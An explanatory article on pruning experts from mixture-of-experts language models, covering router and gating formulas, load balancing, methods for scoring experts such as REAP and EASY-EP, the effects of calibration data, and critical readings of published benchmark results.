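# Expert pruning in mixture-of-experts models: cutting out specialists and locating capabilities

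## Mixture-of-experts models and the two uses of pruning

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a language model that contains many small networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Expert pruning means deleting whole experts from a trained model, usually to save memory. Researchers also use it to study which experts a capability depends on. For example, if a model can still write code after half its experts are deleted, that is evidence about which ones code-writing needs.

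"Expert" is a label for a component and does not imply expertise. Researchers disagree about what experts specialise in, if anything. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) finds that experts in standard models respond to things like prepositions and punctuation, while *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) argues that experts specialise in fine-grained ways that people can interpret.

### Inside an MoE layer

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two parts each. The attention part moves information between tokens. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. Its input for each token is a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers that encodes what the model has computed about that token so far. In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, each layer has one feed-forward network that processes every token. An MoE layer has many feed-forward networks side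 by side, called experts.

A small learned map, the router, computes one score per expert from the hidden state. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores, and each of them computes an output from the same hidden state. The layer multiplies each output by a gating weight derived from the expert's score and adds the results. Some models also have shared experts, which run for every token regardless of the router. Finally, the layer adds the original hidden state back in through the residual connection, so the experts change the hidden state rather than replace it.

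Leaving aside the rescaling that models apply to the input first, the formula that DeepSeek (2024), a Chinese AI company, gives for its model DeepSeek-V3 comes to this:

$$h' = h + \sum_{j=1}^{N_s} S_j(h) + \sum_{i \in K(h)} g_i(h)\,E_i(h)$$

Here h is the hidden state that enters the layer, and h′ is the one that leaves it. N_s is the number of shared experts, and S_j(h) is the output of the j-th shared expert. K(h) is the set of the k routed experts with the highest scores for h. E_i(h) is the output of routed expert i, and g_i(h) is its gating weight. Routed experts outside K(h) do not run.

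Models differ in how they turn scores into gating weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a softmax over the chosen experts only; a softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. If a layer has four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2, the two chosen experts get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. In the models that Wang and colleagues trained, the softmax runs over all the routed experts before the choice, so the same scores would give 0.64 and 0.24, and the rest of the weight goes unused. DeepSeek-V3 squashes each score separately and then divides by the sum over the chosen experts. A gating weight of 0.3 therefore means slightly different things in different models, which can matter when a pruning method ranks experts by gating weight.

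Each layer's router selects experts separately for every token. Expert 5 in one layer has no special relation to expert 5 in the next, and a "set of experts" in the pruning literature is a list of sets, one per layer.

### Why unused experts still cost memory

The examples are three open-weight models. GPT-OSS-20B is the smaller of the two models in OpenAI's model card. Qwen3-30B-A3B comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, and Qwen (2025) describes its design. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model trained from DeepSeek-V3, so it has the same architecture (*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, 2025).

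| Model | Layers | Routed experts per MoE layer | Routed experts run per token | Shared experts per MoE layer | Total parameters | Parameters active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 32 | 4 | none | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61 (the first 3 dense) | 256 | 8 | 1 | 671 billion | 37 billion |

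The last two columns show why people build MoE models and why they prune them. The arithmetic per token depends on the active parameters, so DeepSeek-R1 does as much arithmetic per token as a 37-billion-parameter model. The memory depends on the total parameters, because the next token may use any expert and all of them must be loaded. *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts the requirement for DeepSeek-R1 at about 1,500 GB with two bytes per parameter, or 750 GB with one. Even 750 GB requires sixteen H800 GPUs.

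Running fewer experts per token does not reduce memory use, because every expert stays loaded. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) cut the number from eight to four in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer relative of the Qwen model above. In the best setting, accuracy fell only from 81.65% to 81.30%.

Deleting experts frees memory, but the router still picks k experts from those that remain, so each token needs as much arithmetic as before. Any gain in speed comes indirectly, from fitting the model on less hardware. After deleting half of DeepSeek-R1's routed experts, Dong and colleagues measured 2.99 times the throughput on the same memory budget.

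The amount of memory that pruning can free depends on how much of the model the experts make up. In GPT-OSS-20B, the expert layers account for 19.1 of the 20.9 billion parameters, attention for 0.6 billion and the embeddings (the tables that convert between tokens and vectors) for 1.2 billion. If pruning kept half of the routed experts (50% retention), the model would shrink to roughly 11.4 billion parameters. At 25% retention, it would shrink to about 6.6 billion.

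### Load balancing

Without measures to balance expert use during training, most models would have experts that are easy to prune. An expert that receives more tokens early gets more training on them, improves, and then receives even more. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes the result: the router always selects the same few experts, and the others never get enough training. Developers work hard to prevent this, partly because idle experts waste parameters and uneven use overloads some GPUs while others sit idle.

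The standard remedy is an extra term in the training objective. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{LB} = N_r \sum_{i=1}^{N_r} f_i P_i$$

where N_r is the number of routed experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the router assigns to it. Take four experts with one running per token. If each gets a quarter of the tokens and a quarter of the probability, the term equals 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If one expert gets everything, it equals 4. Training pushes the term down and so spreads the tokens out.

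The extra term also interferes with training the model to predict text. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) proposes an alternative that DeepSeek adopted for V3. The method adds a bias to each expert's score during training, lowering the bias slightly when the expert has received too many tokens and raising it when the expert has received too few. The bias affects only which experts the layer chooses; the gating weights still come from the original scores. DeepSeek-V3 still uses a very weak balancing loss within each sequence, and *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) corrects the common description of the model as having none.

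Across the training data as a whole, a well-balanced model has few idle experts to prune. Experts that are used equally may still differ in importance, since an expert can process its share of tokens and have little effect. Whether a single task also spreads over all the experts depends on how much text the balancing covers at once. Wang and colleagues point out that balancing over a handful of documents pushes the tokens of even one document across many experts. Balancing over a large and varied batch is looser, so mathematical text can rely more on some experts as long as other text uses the rest enough to even out the totals.

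There is decent evidence that the balancing method affects how much experts specialise. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) compares models trained with local and large-batch balancing, and finds that the experts used heavily for code or mathematics stand out much more clearly with large-batch balancing. DeepSeek found the same tendency in a pair of 16-billion-parameter models, where the one with bias-based balancing specialised more by domain than the one with a balancing loss. Qwen chose large-batch balancing for Qwen3 to encourage specialisation. Other things equal, I expect such models to be better suited to single-task pruning than models with strict local balancing.

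### Compression and specialist extraction

People prune experts for two purposes. In general compression, they try to keep everything the model can do while making it smaller, and they measure success by the average score across varied benchmarks. In specialist extraction, they try to preserve performance on one task or domain and accept losses elsewhere.

*Not All Experts are Equal* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tried both uses of pruning on Mixtral 8x7B, an early open MoE model that has eight experts per layer and runs two per token. The researchers ran the model on sample text to choose which six experts to keep in each layer (75% retention). With general web text as the sample, the average over eight general benchmarks fell only from 67.58 to 64.22, but the score on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, fell from 58.61 to 41.02. That is not far above the 36.39 left by deleting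 experts at random. With competition mathematics problems as the sample, the GSM8K score was 51.25. At 50% retention, the GSM8K scores were 24.87 with web text, 37.07 with mathematics and 0.68 with random deletion. The web text and the mathematics led to the same choice of experts in only four layers.

A result like this is also evidence about where the model holds its mathematical ability. Routing statistics can show which experts run on mathematical text, but an expert may run on it without affecting the answer. Deleting the expert directly tests whether the answer depends on it. Four terms help in interpreting such tests, and Dong and colleagues' work on DeepSeek-R1 has an example of each.

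Sufficiency means that the kept parts, together with the unpruned rest of the model, can do the task. Dong and colleagues kept 128 of the 256 routed experts in each layer, choosing them on 25 examples from the task's domain. The pruned model scored 79.17 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 77.08 for the full model. With a random half of the experts, it scored 8.33, so the choice of experts mattered. But the deleted half may have held a second copy of the ability, which a sufficiency test cannot detect.

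Experts are necessary for a task if the model fails at it without them. Dong and colleagues tested this separately. They ranked the experts in each layer by total gating weight on mathematics, code and science, and deleted those in the top 128 for only one domain. Deleting the mathematics-only experts lowered the model's AIME 2024 score from 77.08 to 67.33. Those experts clearly contribute, but the model keeps most of its performance without them, so they are necessary only in a weak sense.

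The deletion is selective if it harms the task clearly more than it harms other tasks, and more than deleting the same number of random experts would. The same deletion lowered the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by 1.72 points and raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, by 1.95. This meets the first condition, but the experiment did not include a comparison with deleting random experts.

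In a double dissociation, removing set A harms task 1 but not task 2, and removing set B harms task 2 but not task 1. Deleting the code-only experts lowered the LiveCodeBench score by 6.64 points and raised the AIME 2024 score by 1.59, the reverse of the mathematics result. This pattern rules out the explanation that one of the tasks is simply fragile and suffers from any damage. The small gains are probably noise, since AIME 2024 has only thirty problems and each is worth 3.3 points.

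### What pruning leaves in place

None of these tests can isolate a capability in the routed experts alone, because expert pruning normally leaves the attention layers, the embeddings and any shared experts intact. In DeepSeek-R1, the first three layers, which are dense, also remain.

Shared experts in particular may hold part of a capability that pruning seems to locate in the routed experts. According to *Beyond Task-Agnostic* (2026), the shared experts in an earlier DeepSeek model were meant to capture common knowledge so that the routed experts could specialise. Shared experts can also be large. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports that the one shared expert in Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B is three times as wide as a routed expert. If a mathematics specialist cut from such a model works, the routed experts it keeps supply something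 that the always-active parts lack, but this doesn't show how much of the mathematical ability those experts hold.

### The procedure in order

Most expert pruning follows the same six steps, though some studies skip the fifth.

1. Calibrate: run the full model on a sample of text, the calibration data, and record what happens in each MoE layer. Lu and colleagues used 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens.
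2. Score: give each expert, or each candidate set of experts, a number for how much it matters on that text.
3. Choose: fix the retention and decide which experts to keep in each layer.
4. Delete: remove the other experts, along with their entries in the router.
5. Repair: train the pruned model briefly to restore lost performance, a step also known as recovery tuning.
6. Test: measure the pruned model on the target task and, for any claim about where a capability sits, on other tasks and against random deletion.

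Further training after pruning can restore lost performance, which helps when the goal is a smaller model but makes it harder to locate capabilities by removing experts. Lu and colleagues pruned Mixtral to 75% of its experts, using either web text or mathematics to choose which experts to keep. The two pruned models' GSM8K scores differed by 10 points. After further training on mathematics problems, both scored 79.53, compared with 81.35 for the full model after the same training.

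## How experts are scored on examples of a task

An expert's score on the calibration data determines whether it is kept, and therefore whether it seems to hold the ability. Two reasonable scoring methods can rank the same experts in opposite orders on the same text.

### What goes in and what researchers record

Dong and colleagues had the unpruned model solve their 25 calibration problems and appended each solution to its problem. The model's own solutions belong in the sample because a reasoning model generates most of the tokens it processes, and the router may select different experts for a derivation than for a question. They tested this on DeepSeek-R1 with half of the experts kept. Problems and solutions together gave 79.17 on AIME 2024 and 61.11 on LiveCodeBench. Problems alone gave 66.00 and 50.90, and solutions alone gave 77.33 and 59.28. On the GPQA science questions, all three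 scores were within a point of one another. DeepSeek-V3-0324, a non-reasoning model with the same architecture, was more sensitive to leaving out the solutions. It scored 14.97 on LiveCodeBench with problems alone and 46.71 with solutions included.

For each token in each MoE layer, researchers record which experts the router chose, their gating weights, and the length (norm) of each chosen expert's output vector. Some scores also use the hidden state before and after the routed experts. In the formulas below, which apply to one layer at a time, $g_{i,t}$ is the gating weight of expert i on token t (zero if the router did not choose that expert), $e_{i,t}$ is the expert's output, T is the number of calibration tokens, and $n_i$ is the number of tokens on which expert i runs.

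### The formulas

Activation frequency counts the tokens that an expert serves:

$$f_i = n_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[g_{i,t} > 0]$$

The summed gating weight, which Dong and colleagues call the gating score, also takes into account how strongly the router favoured the expert each time:

$$r_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_{i,t}$$

Routing mass is the same sum divided by the number of calibration tokens:

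$$m_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_{i,t}$$

Dividing every expert's sum by T, the total number of tokens, leaves the ranking unchanged, but dividing by $n_i$, the number of tokens routed to that expert, can reverse it. The two are easy to confuse. MoNE, a pruning method, multiplies a usage term by the variance of an expert's output. Its published formula averages the routing weight over the expert's own tokens, but Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) found in *What We Keep of What We Forget* that its code averages over all tokens.

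None of these three scores depends on what the expert outputs. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, add the output norm and average over the tokens on which the expert runs:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t:\,g_{i,t}>0} g_{i,t}\,\lVert e_{i,t}\rVert$$

The score comes from the change in a layer's output when one expert is removed. In the derivation, the router then rescales the remaining gating weights by $1/(1-g_{i,t})$. If the removed expert's weight is small, that factor is close to 1, and the change is roughly the expert's own contribution, whose length is $g_{i,t}\lVert e_{i,t}\rVert$. The approximation is decent for a model that runs eight experts per token, where a typical weight of 0.125 gives a factor of 1.14, but poor for an expert with a weight of 0.4, where the factor is 1.67.

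EASY-EP, the method of Dong and colleagues, uses the same product of gating weight and output norm, but sums it over tokens and gives some tokens more weight:

$$I_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_{i,t}\,\lVert e_{i,t}\rVert\, s_t, \qquad s_t = 1 - \cos(h_t, \tilde h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the token's hidden state before the routed experts add their outputs, and $\tilde h_t$ is the state afterwards. Their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. If the experts barely change the hidden state's direction, $s_t$ is close to zero and the token has little weight in the experts' scores. Dong and colleagues found tokens for which the cosine exceeded 0.99 in some layers, so replacing the experts there would have changed little.

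Expert-level Fisher importance measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to an expert's weights:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert \nabla_{\theta_i} L_m \rVert^2$$

$L_m$ is the prediction loss on calibration sample m, and $\theta_i$ denotes all the weights of expert i. Ali and colleagues describe this quantity as part of COMPEL, a pruning method that uses it to decide how much of the deleted experts' weights to merge into each surviving expert. Its advantage is that it depends on the loss, so an expert whose large output has little effect on later layers would score high under REAP but low here. However, the gradient describes the effect of small changes to the weights, and deleting an expert is a large change. Computing the gradient also requires a backward pass, which takes substantial computing resources for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, whereas EASY-EP needs only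 one forward pass.

### One example, opposite rankings

Suppose the calibration text has 100 tokens. Expert A runs on 60 of them, each time with a gating weight of 0.3 and an output norm of 1. Expert B runs on only 5, with a gating weight of 0.4 and an output norm of 10.

| Score | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation frequency | 60 | 5 |
| Summed gating weight | 18 | 2 |
| Routing mass | 0.18 | 0.02 |
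| Mean gating weight over own tokens | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| REAP | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| Summed gating weight × norm | 18 | 20 |

If only one of the two experts can stay, frequency keeps A and REAP keeps B, so researchers using different scores would disagree about which expert the task relies on, even with data from the same run. Summed gating weight times norm is almost equal for the two, at 18 for A and 20 for B, so EASY-EP's ranking would depend mainly on its token weights, which are one minus the cosine. If the cosine is 0.95 on A's tokens and 0.80 on B's, A scores 18 × 0.05 = 0.9 and B scores 20 × 0.20 = 4. Fisher importance could favor either expert, because these numbers do not determine the loss.

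Expert A makes many small adjustments, while B makes a few large ones. Frequency doesn't account for the size of the adjustments. REAP averages their size over only the tokens an expert processes, so B would get the same score if it had made just one adjustment of that average size. An average over so few tokens is also noisy. Which expert matters more for the task depends on whether B's five tokens determine the answer. A large output doesn't guarantee that they do, since other experts may cancel it.

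Scoring by frequency undervalued an important expert in at least one clear case. Ali and colleagues removed half of the routed experts from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 64 per layer. Selection by frequency deleted a "super expert", one that creates extremely large activations, and the model collapsed. When they kept that expert and deleted the other 831 chosen for removal, the model averaged 60.64 on nine multiple-choice tests, about the same as REAP's 60.46. The full model averages 67.15.

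In the same study, the choice of score mattered more for OLMoE, another model with 64 experts per layer. At 50% retention, and with the same treatment of the surviving experts, frequency gave an average of 43.88, REAP 49.00, and MoNE's score 51.48. A score that sums the squared gating weight times the squared norm gave the best result, 53.08. In the example above, that score would be 5.4 for A and 80 for B, so it depends on how often an expert runs but gives heavy weight to large outputs. Each of the other scores deleted a set of experts that shared about 80% of its members with MoNE's set.

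The choice of score can matter little in one model and a great deal in another. Lasby and colleagues pruned half the experts from two models with 128 routed experts per layer and averaged the results on two mathematics benchmarks. Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 87.1% when pruned by frequency and 87.5% when pruned by REAP, against 88.7% for the full model. GLM-4.5-Air averaged 61.3% when pruned by frequency and 87.3% when pruned by REAP, against 88.2% for the full model. A conclusion about where an ability is located would be more credible if both scores led to it, as they might in Qwen3-30B-A3B, than if it rested on only one.

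### EASY-EP on DeepSeek-R1

Dong and colleagues compared the scoring methods on eight benchmarks, choosing experts separately for each domain. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 256 routed experts per layer, averages 67.20. With 128 experts kept, the average is 66.55 using EASY-EP, 56.49 using summed gating weight, 31.59 using frequency and 17.44 using random selection. Frequency and summed gating weight agree on about 90% of the experts to keep, so most of the 25-point gap between them comes from the roughly 10% on which they differ.

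With 64 experts, EASY-EP averages 45.22 and summed gating weight averages 8.75. Random selection (3.26) does slightly better than frequency (2.58). The researchers also tested the two parts of their score separately at this level. On AIME 2024, gating weight alone scored 2.67. Multiplying it by the output norm raised the score to 65.33, multiplying it by the token weight raised it to 70.00, and using both raised it to 72.81. Combining the two parts helped more on LiveCodeBench, where gating weight scored 0.00 alone, 27.54 with the norm, 19.76 with the token weight and 42.51 with both.

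The exact margins may be unreliable. At 128 experts, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3-0324 have identical results for summed gating weight on both LiveCodeBench (47.60) and GPQA (63.78), which looks like a copying error. At 64 experts, DeepSeek-R1 with summed gating weight scores 14.97 on LiveCodeBench in the main comparison but 0.00 in the test of the separate parts. The science calibration examples also come from GPQA-Main, which contains the GPQA-Diamond test questions, so some test questions may have been used for calibration. The mathematics result doesn't have this problem, since its calibration problems come from AIME 2023. EASY-EP's lead over frequency on DeepSeek-R1 is far too large for these issues to explain.

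The table gives EASY-EP's scores by benchmark for both models. HMMT is a mathematics competition, USMLE consists of questions from US medical licensing exams, FinanceIQ tests financial knowledge, and AgentBench-OS has the model carry out tasks in an operating system.

| Benchmark | R1, full | R1, 128 experts | R1, 64 experts | V3-0324, full | V3-0324, 128 experts | V3-0324, 64 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
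| AIME 2024 | 77.08 | 79.17 | 72.81 | 55.73 | 55.21 | 53.12 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.67 | 68.33 | 55.10 | 47.71 | 46.88 | 41.56 |
| HMMT 2025 | 44.38 | 45.31 | 38.02 | 28.75 | 31.56 | 28.85 |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.32 | 61.11 | 42.51 | 48.50 | 46.71 | 27.99 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 70.91 | 70.12 | 67.47 | 66.87 | 65.25 | 57.35 |
| USMLE | 92.66 | 91.67 | 26.63 | 87.51 | 86.72 | 84.57 |
| FinanceIQ | 82.10 | 78.80 | 33.90 | 64.22 | 63.58 | 72.50 |
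| AgentBench-OS | 40.51 | 37.92 | 27.26 | 33.33 | 37.08 | 27.55 |
| Average as published | 67.20 | 66.55 | 45.22 | 54.08 | 54.12 | 49.19 |

### Does medicine need more experts?

The number of experts a domain needs evidently depends on the model's later training as well as on the domain. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3-0324 both derive from DeepSeek-V3 and have the same number of experts per layer before pruning. With 64 experts left per layer, DeepSeek-R1 keeps most of its AIME 2024 score but falls from 92.66 to 26.63 on USMLE, while DeepSeek-V3-0324 still scores 84.57 on USMLE. This difference counts heavily against the explanation that medical knowledge is spread over more experts than mathematical skill. On FinanceIQ, DeepSeek-R1 loses 48 points and DeepSeek-V3-0324 gains 8.

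It is also unclear how much of the drop in DeepSeek-R1's score is due to lost medical knowledge. The USMLE questions are multiple choice, so guessing should give at least 20%. The model scored 0.86% when Dong and colleagues chose the 64 experts by summed gating weight, and zero when they chose them by frequency. At scores that far below chance, the model is mostly failing to produce a usable answer. EASY-EP's 26.63% may also reflect both wrong and missing answers.

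Dong and colleagues suggest that pruned reasoning models keep their domain abilities but lose the ability to generate long responses. The mathematics results don't fit this explanation well, because competition problems call for long derivations and the AIME scores hold up fairly well. The medical solutions may instead have been shorter, so that 25 examples gave fewer tokens for ranking the experts. Counting the unfinished responses and repeating the selection with more medical text would help distinguish these explanations. Until then, the result supports only the claim that the 64 experts per layer that EASY-EP chose from 25 examples are not enough for DeepSeek-R1 to pass this test.

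### How much calibration text, and of what kind

For a narrow domain, a small sample is enough to choose the experts. Dong and colleagues found that a single example gave poor results because the selection followed the quirks of that example. Performance rose quickly with more examples and came close to the full model's. EASY-EP chose 93% of the same experts from 10 examples as from 25. Still, 25 examples can be a fair amount of text when a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens per problem. Lasby and colleagues used about two million tokens for their smaller models.

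Adding more calibration text of the same kind seems to improve pruning little. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept 24 of the 32 experts in each layer of GPT-OSS-20B and varied the number of calibration sequences. They found no consistent improvement from larger sets beyond a small sample. They chose experts by how well the remaining experts together reproduced each layer's output, so the finding is not limited to methods that score experts individually.

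The kind of calibration text matters far more than the amount. In the models that Ali and colleagues tested, changing the text's domain altered the set of deleted experts four to nine times as much as drawing a new sample of general text. Dong and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 scored zero on both AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench when they calibrated on general web text and kept half the experts. Its GPQA score was 28.92, close to the 25 expected from guessing.

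Calibrating on text about the right subject is not enough either. When Dong and colleagues calibrated on pretraining text from the right domain, DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.33 on AIME 2024, compared with 79.17 when they calibrated on solved problems. The model evidently uses largely different experts for a text about mathematics and a worked solution. An expert's high score on solved problems may therefore reflect the form of the text, such as step-by-step reasoning, as much as its subject.

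A model pruned for one domain keeps part of its ability in others. With 128 experts chosen on science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.64 on AIME 2024 and 75.88 on USMLE. With experts chosen on code, it scored 38.00 and 41.79. Scores fell most on operating-system tasks, from 40.51 for the full model to 3.47 with the mathematics experts, 4.17 with the science experts and 15.97 with the code experts.

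Salim and colleagues report a much smaller effect of domain. They calibrated GPT-OSS-20B on competition mathematics and on C4, a general web text corpus. On MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, calibrating on mathematics gave 40.8% and calibrating on C4 gave 38.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, C4 gave 61.7% and mathematics gave 58.5%. They found that English calibration text worked well for seven languages under moderate pruning, but less well under heavier pruning.

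Their choice of tests may account for much of the disagreement with Dong and colleagues. In the domain comparison, every pruned model beat the unpruned one, which scored 36.5% and 56.3%, so these scores may not reliably show how much ability survived. A severely damaged model can also still do well on multiple-choice tests. Ali and colleagues used general text to choose the experts and replaced each deleted expert with its average output, as MoNE does. With 75% of the experts retained, their models kept 92–97% of their original multiple-choice accuracy. They kept only 5–65% of their original score on GSM8K, where the model must write out a solution, and 0–17% on code.

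Calibrating on the task being tested can prevent most of that loss. When Ali and colleagues calibrated OLMoE on GSM8K training problems, it scored 44.28 on the test problems at 50% retention, against 45.49 for the full model. The choice of calibration data also matters for code generation, where some of the models that Lasby and colleagues pruned scored zero after calibration on C4.

Adding the missing kind of data to the calibration set can help without obviously harming other results. In *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the original calibration set consisted mainly of conversations about natural photographs, with few charts or documents. With half of its experts removed, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL did poorly on ChartQA, a test of questions about charts. A mixed calibration set raised its score by 13.9 points, and results on the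 other tests stayed level or improved.

### Scoring on several corpora

A model that has to serve several domains needs experts from each, and pooling all the calibration text may not secure them. EASY-EP sums over tokens, so a domain with long solutions would dominate a pooled score. Dong and colleagues therefore divide each expert's score in a domain by the total for all experts in the layer, and then add up the shares:

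$$I^{\text{mix}}_i = \sum_{d} \frac{I_{i,d}}{\sum_j I_{j,d}}$$

$I_{i,d}$ is the EASY-EP score of expert i on domain d. When these scores are combined across the domains to choose 128 experts, a single pruned DeepSeek-R1 averages 61.47 on the eight benchmarks, about five points below the separate specialists. Most of the loss is in finance, where the score falls from 78.80 to 57.95. Choosing experts by summed gating weight, also combined across the domains, gives an average of 31.67.

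Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mosaic Pruning*, try to keep experts with different strengths. They start with a core of general experts, chosen because together they best reproduce the layer's output. For the remaining places, they run the model on text from several domains and sort the tokens into clusters by hidden state, with as many clusters as there are places to fill. They then measure how well each remaining expert, running alone, reproduces the layer's output in each cluster. Experts that do well and badly on the same clusters go into one group, and one expert from each group stays. The choice within a group depends on how unevenly an expert's router probability is spread over the tokens:

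$$V_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} q_{i,t}\log_2(T q_{i,t}), \qquad q_{i,t} = \frac{p_{i,t}}{\sum_u p_{i,u}}$$

Here $p_{i,t}$ is the router's probability for expert i on token t, including tokens where the expert does not run. An expert gets 0 if its probability is the same on every token, and 2 if its probability is spread evenly over a quarter of the tokens and is zero on the rest. Experts with narrow use score higher, but the tokens they are used on could be punctuation just as easily as medical text.

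The baseline was Lu and colleagues' method, which chooses experts as a set by how well they reproduce the layer's output together. With four of Mixtral 8x7B's eight experts kept, Mosaic Pruning raised the average on seven general tests from 62.41 to 68.96. With six kept, the average rose less, from 72.73 to 74.01. For Qwen1.5-MoE with 40 of 60 experts kept, it rose from 38.60 to 55.74. Hu and colleagues also ran the baseline with their mixed calibration text. Its average barely changed for Mixtral with six experts, at 72.79, and fell from 55.11 to 49.47 for Qwen1.5-MoE with 50. So on general tests, the grouping and the selection rule matter more than the broader calibration text.

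The evidence on specialised tasks is harder to interpret. Mixtral pruned to six experts scored 51.33 on GSM8K with Mosaic Pruning and 28.73 with the baseline method, but the baseline was calibrated only on general web text. Lu and colleagues added 10 points to the GSM8K score of a similarly pruned Mixtral just by calibrating on mathematics, so the difference in calibration text may account for part of the gap. The code results are inconsistent. With four experts, Mosaic Pruning raised Mixtral's score on the programming test HumanEval from 1.22 to 71.34, but the same model scored only 10.89 on MBPP, another set of short programming problems.

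*Generic Expert Coverage for Pruning Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler remedy, Generic TB-Coverage, which uses no task data. The method computes a REAP-style score separately on WikiText2, a set of encyclopedia articles, and on C4. It then builds a list of protected experts by taking the best unlisted expert from each ranking in turn. If WikiText2 ranks the experts 1, 2, 3 and C4 ranks them 2, 4, 1, the first four protected experts are 1, 2, 3 and 4. An expert that ranks near the top on one corpus is therefore protected even if its average score is unremarkable. The method adds the protected experts to a set chosen to reproduce each layer's output on C4, then removes the unprotected experts with the lowest average scores until the right number remains.

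Zeng and colleagues report average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests. Guessing would give about 37.5%.

| Model | Retention | Generic TB-Coverage | Reconstruction on C4 | REAP, calibrated on code | Random, mean of six runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 75% | 66.2 | 65.5 | 62.9 | 64.5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 50% | 59.8 | 51.9 | 55.2 | 53.5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 25% | 44.8 | 40.7 | 43.8 | 41.7 |
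| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 75% | 68.3 | 67.8 | 64.9 | 56.8 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 50% | 60.6 | 57.1 | 54.2 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 25% | 44.8 | 40.4 | 39.5 | 40.3 |

The gains at 50% retention are the most convincing. At 25%, every method scores within eight points of guessing. The reported settings at 25% also contradict the method's description. The number of protected experts should never exceed the number kept, but the paper lists 20 protected experts for Qwen1.5-MoE and 24 for DeepSeek-MoE-16B, where only 15 and 16 remain. The comparison with REAP is uneven too, because Zeng and colleagues regard REAP's code calibration as a task-specific advantage, yet none of the six tests involves code. They also did not compare their rule with a simple average of the two corpus scores, so the benefit of separate rankings is unproven.

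At 75% retention, a single random deletion is too noisy a control to show that a score found the right experts. Of their six random selections for Qwen1.5-MoE, one scored 66.9, which beats Generic TB-Coverage, and the worst scored 60.4. For DeepSeek-MoE-16B at the same retention, the standard deviation across random selections was 11.6 points.

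## What deletion does to a layer, and why experts must be chosen together

Frequency, REAP and EASY-EP score experts one at a time, using measurements from the full model. After deletion, the router sends tokens to experts that would not otherwise have run and weights the remaining experts differently. An expert's score may therefore poorly predict the damage from deleting it, especially when other experts are deleted too.

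### One token through a pruned layer

In the earlier example, the layer's four experts had scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and experts 1 and 2 ran with gating weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Suppose expert 1 outputs (4, 0), expert 2 outputs (0, 2), and expert 3 would output (2, 0) if it ran. The layer's routed output is then 0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2) = (2.92, 0.54).

If we delete expert 1, the router picks experts 2 and 3, whose scores of 1 and 0 again give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The output becomes 0.73 × (0, 2) + 0.27 × (2, 0) = (0.54, 1.46). Expert 2's contribution has nearly tripled, although its parameters are unchanged.

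Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, follow Lasby and colleagues in splitting the change into two parts:

$$y - y' = \Big[\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{deleted}} g_j e_j - \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{replacements}} g'_i e_i\Big] + \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{survivors}} (g_k - g'_k)\,e_k$$

Here y and y′ are the layer's routed output before and after deletion. An expert's output is e, and g and g′ are the old and new gating weights. The sums cover only experts that run on the token, before or after the deletion. The bracketed term is the substitution error, which comes from swapping one expert for another. The last sum is the renormalisation error, which comes from reweighting the experts that stay. In the example, the substitution error has a length of about 2.4 and the renormalisation error about 0.9.

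Both papers treat the renormalisation error as small and focus on the substitution error. Like the approximation behind REAP's score, this simplification works less well for models that run only two experts, such as Mixtral. If expert 2 were deleted instead of expert 1 in the example, expert 1's weight would rise from 0.73 to 0.88, and the renormalisation and substitution errors would be about equal, at 0.6 each.

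### Masking an expert and deleting it

Lu and colleagues delete an expert together with its row of the router, so the layer no longer computes a score for it. Masking saves no memory because it only blocks the expert during the calculation, but researchers can undo it, which makes it convenient for experiments.

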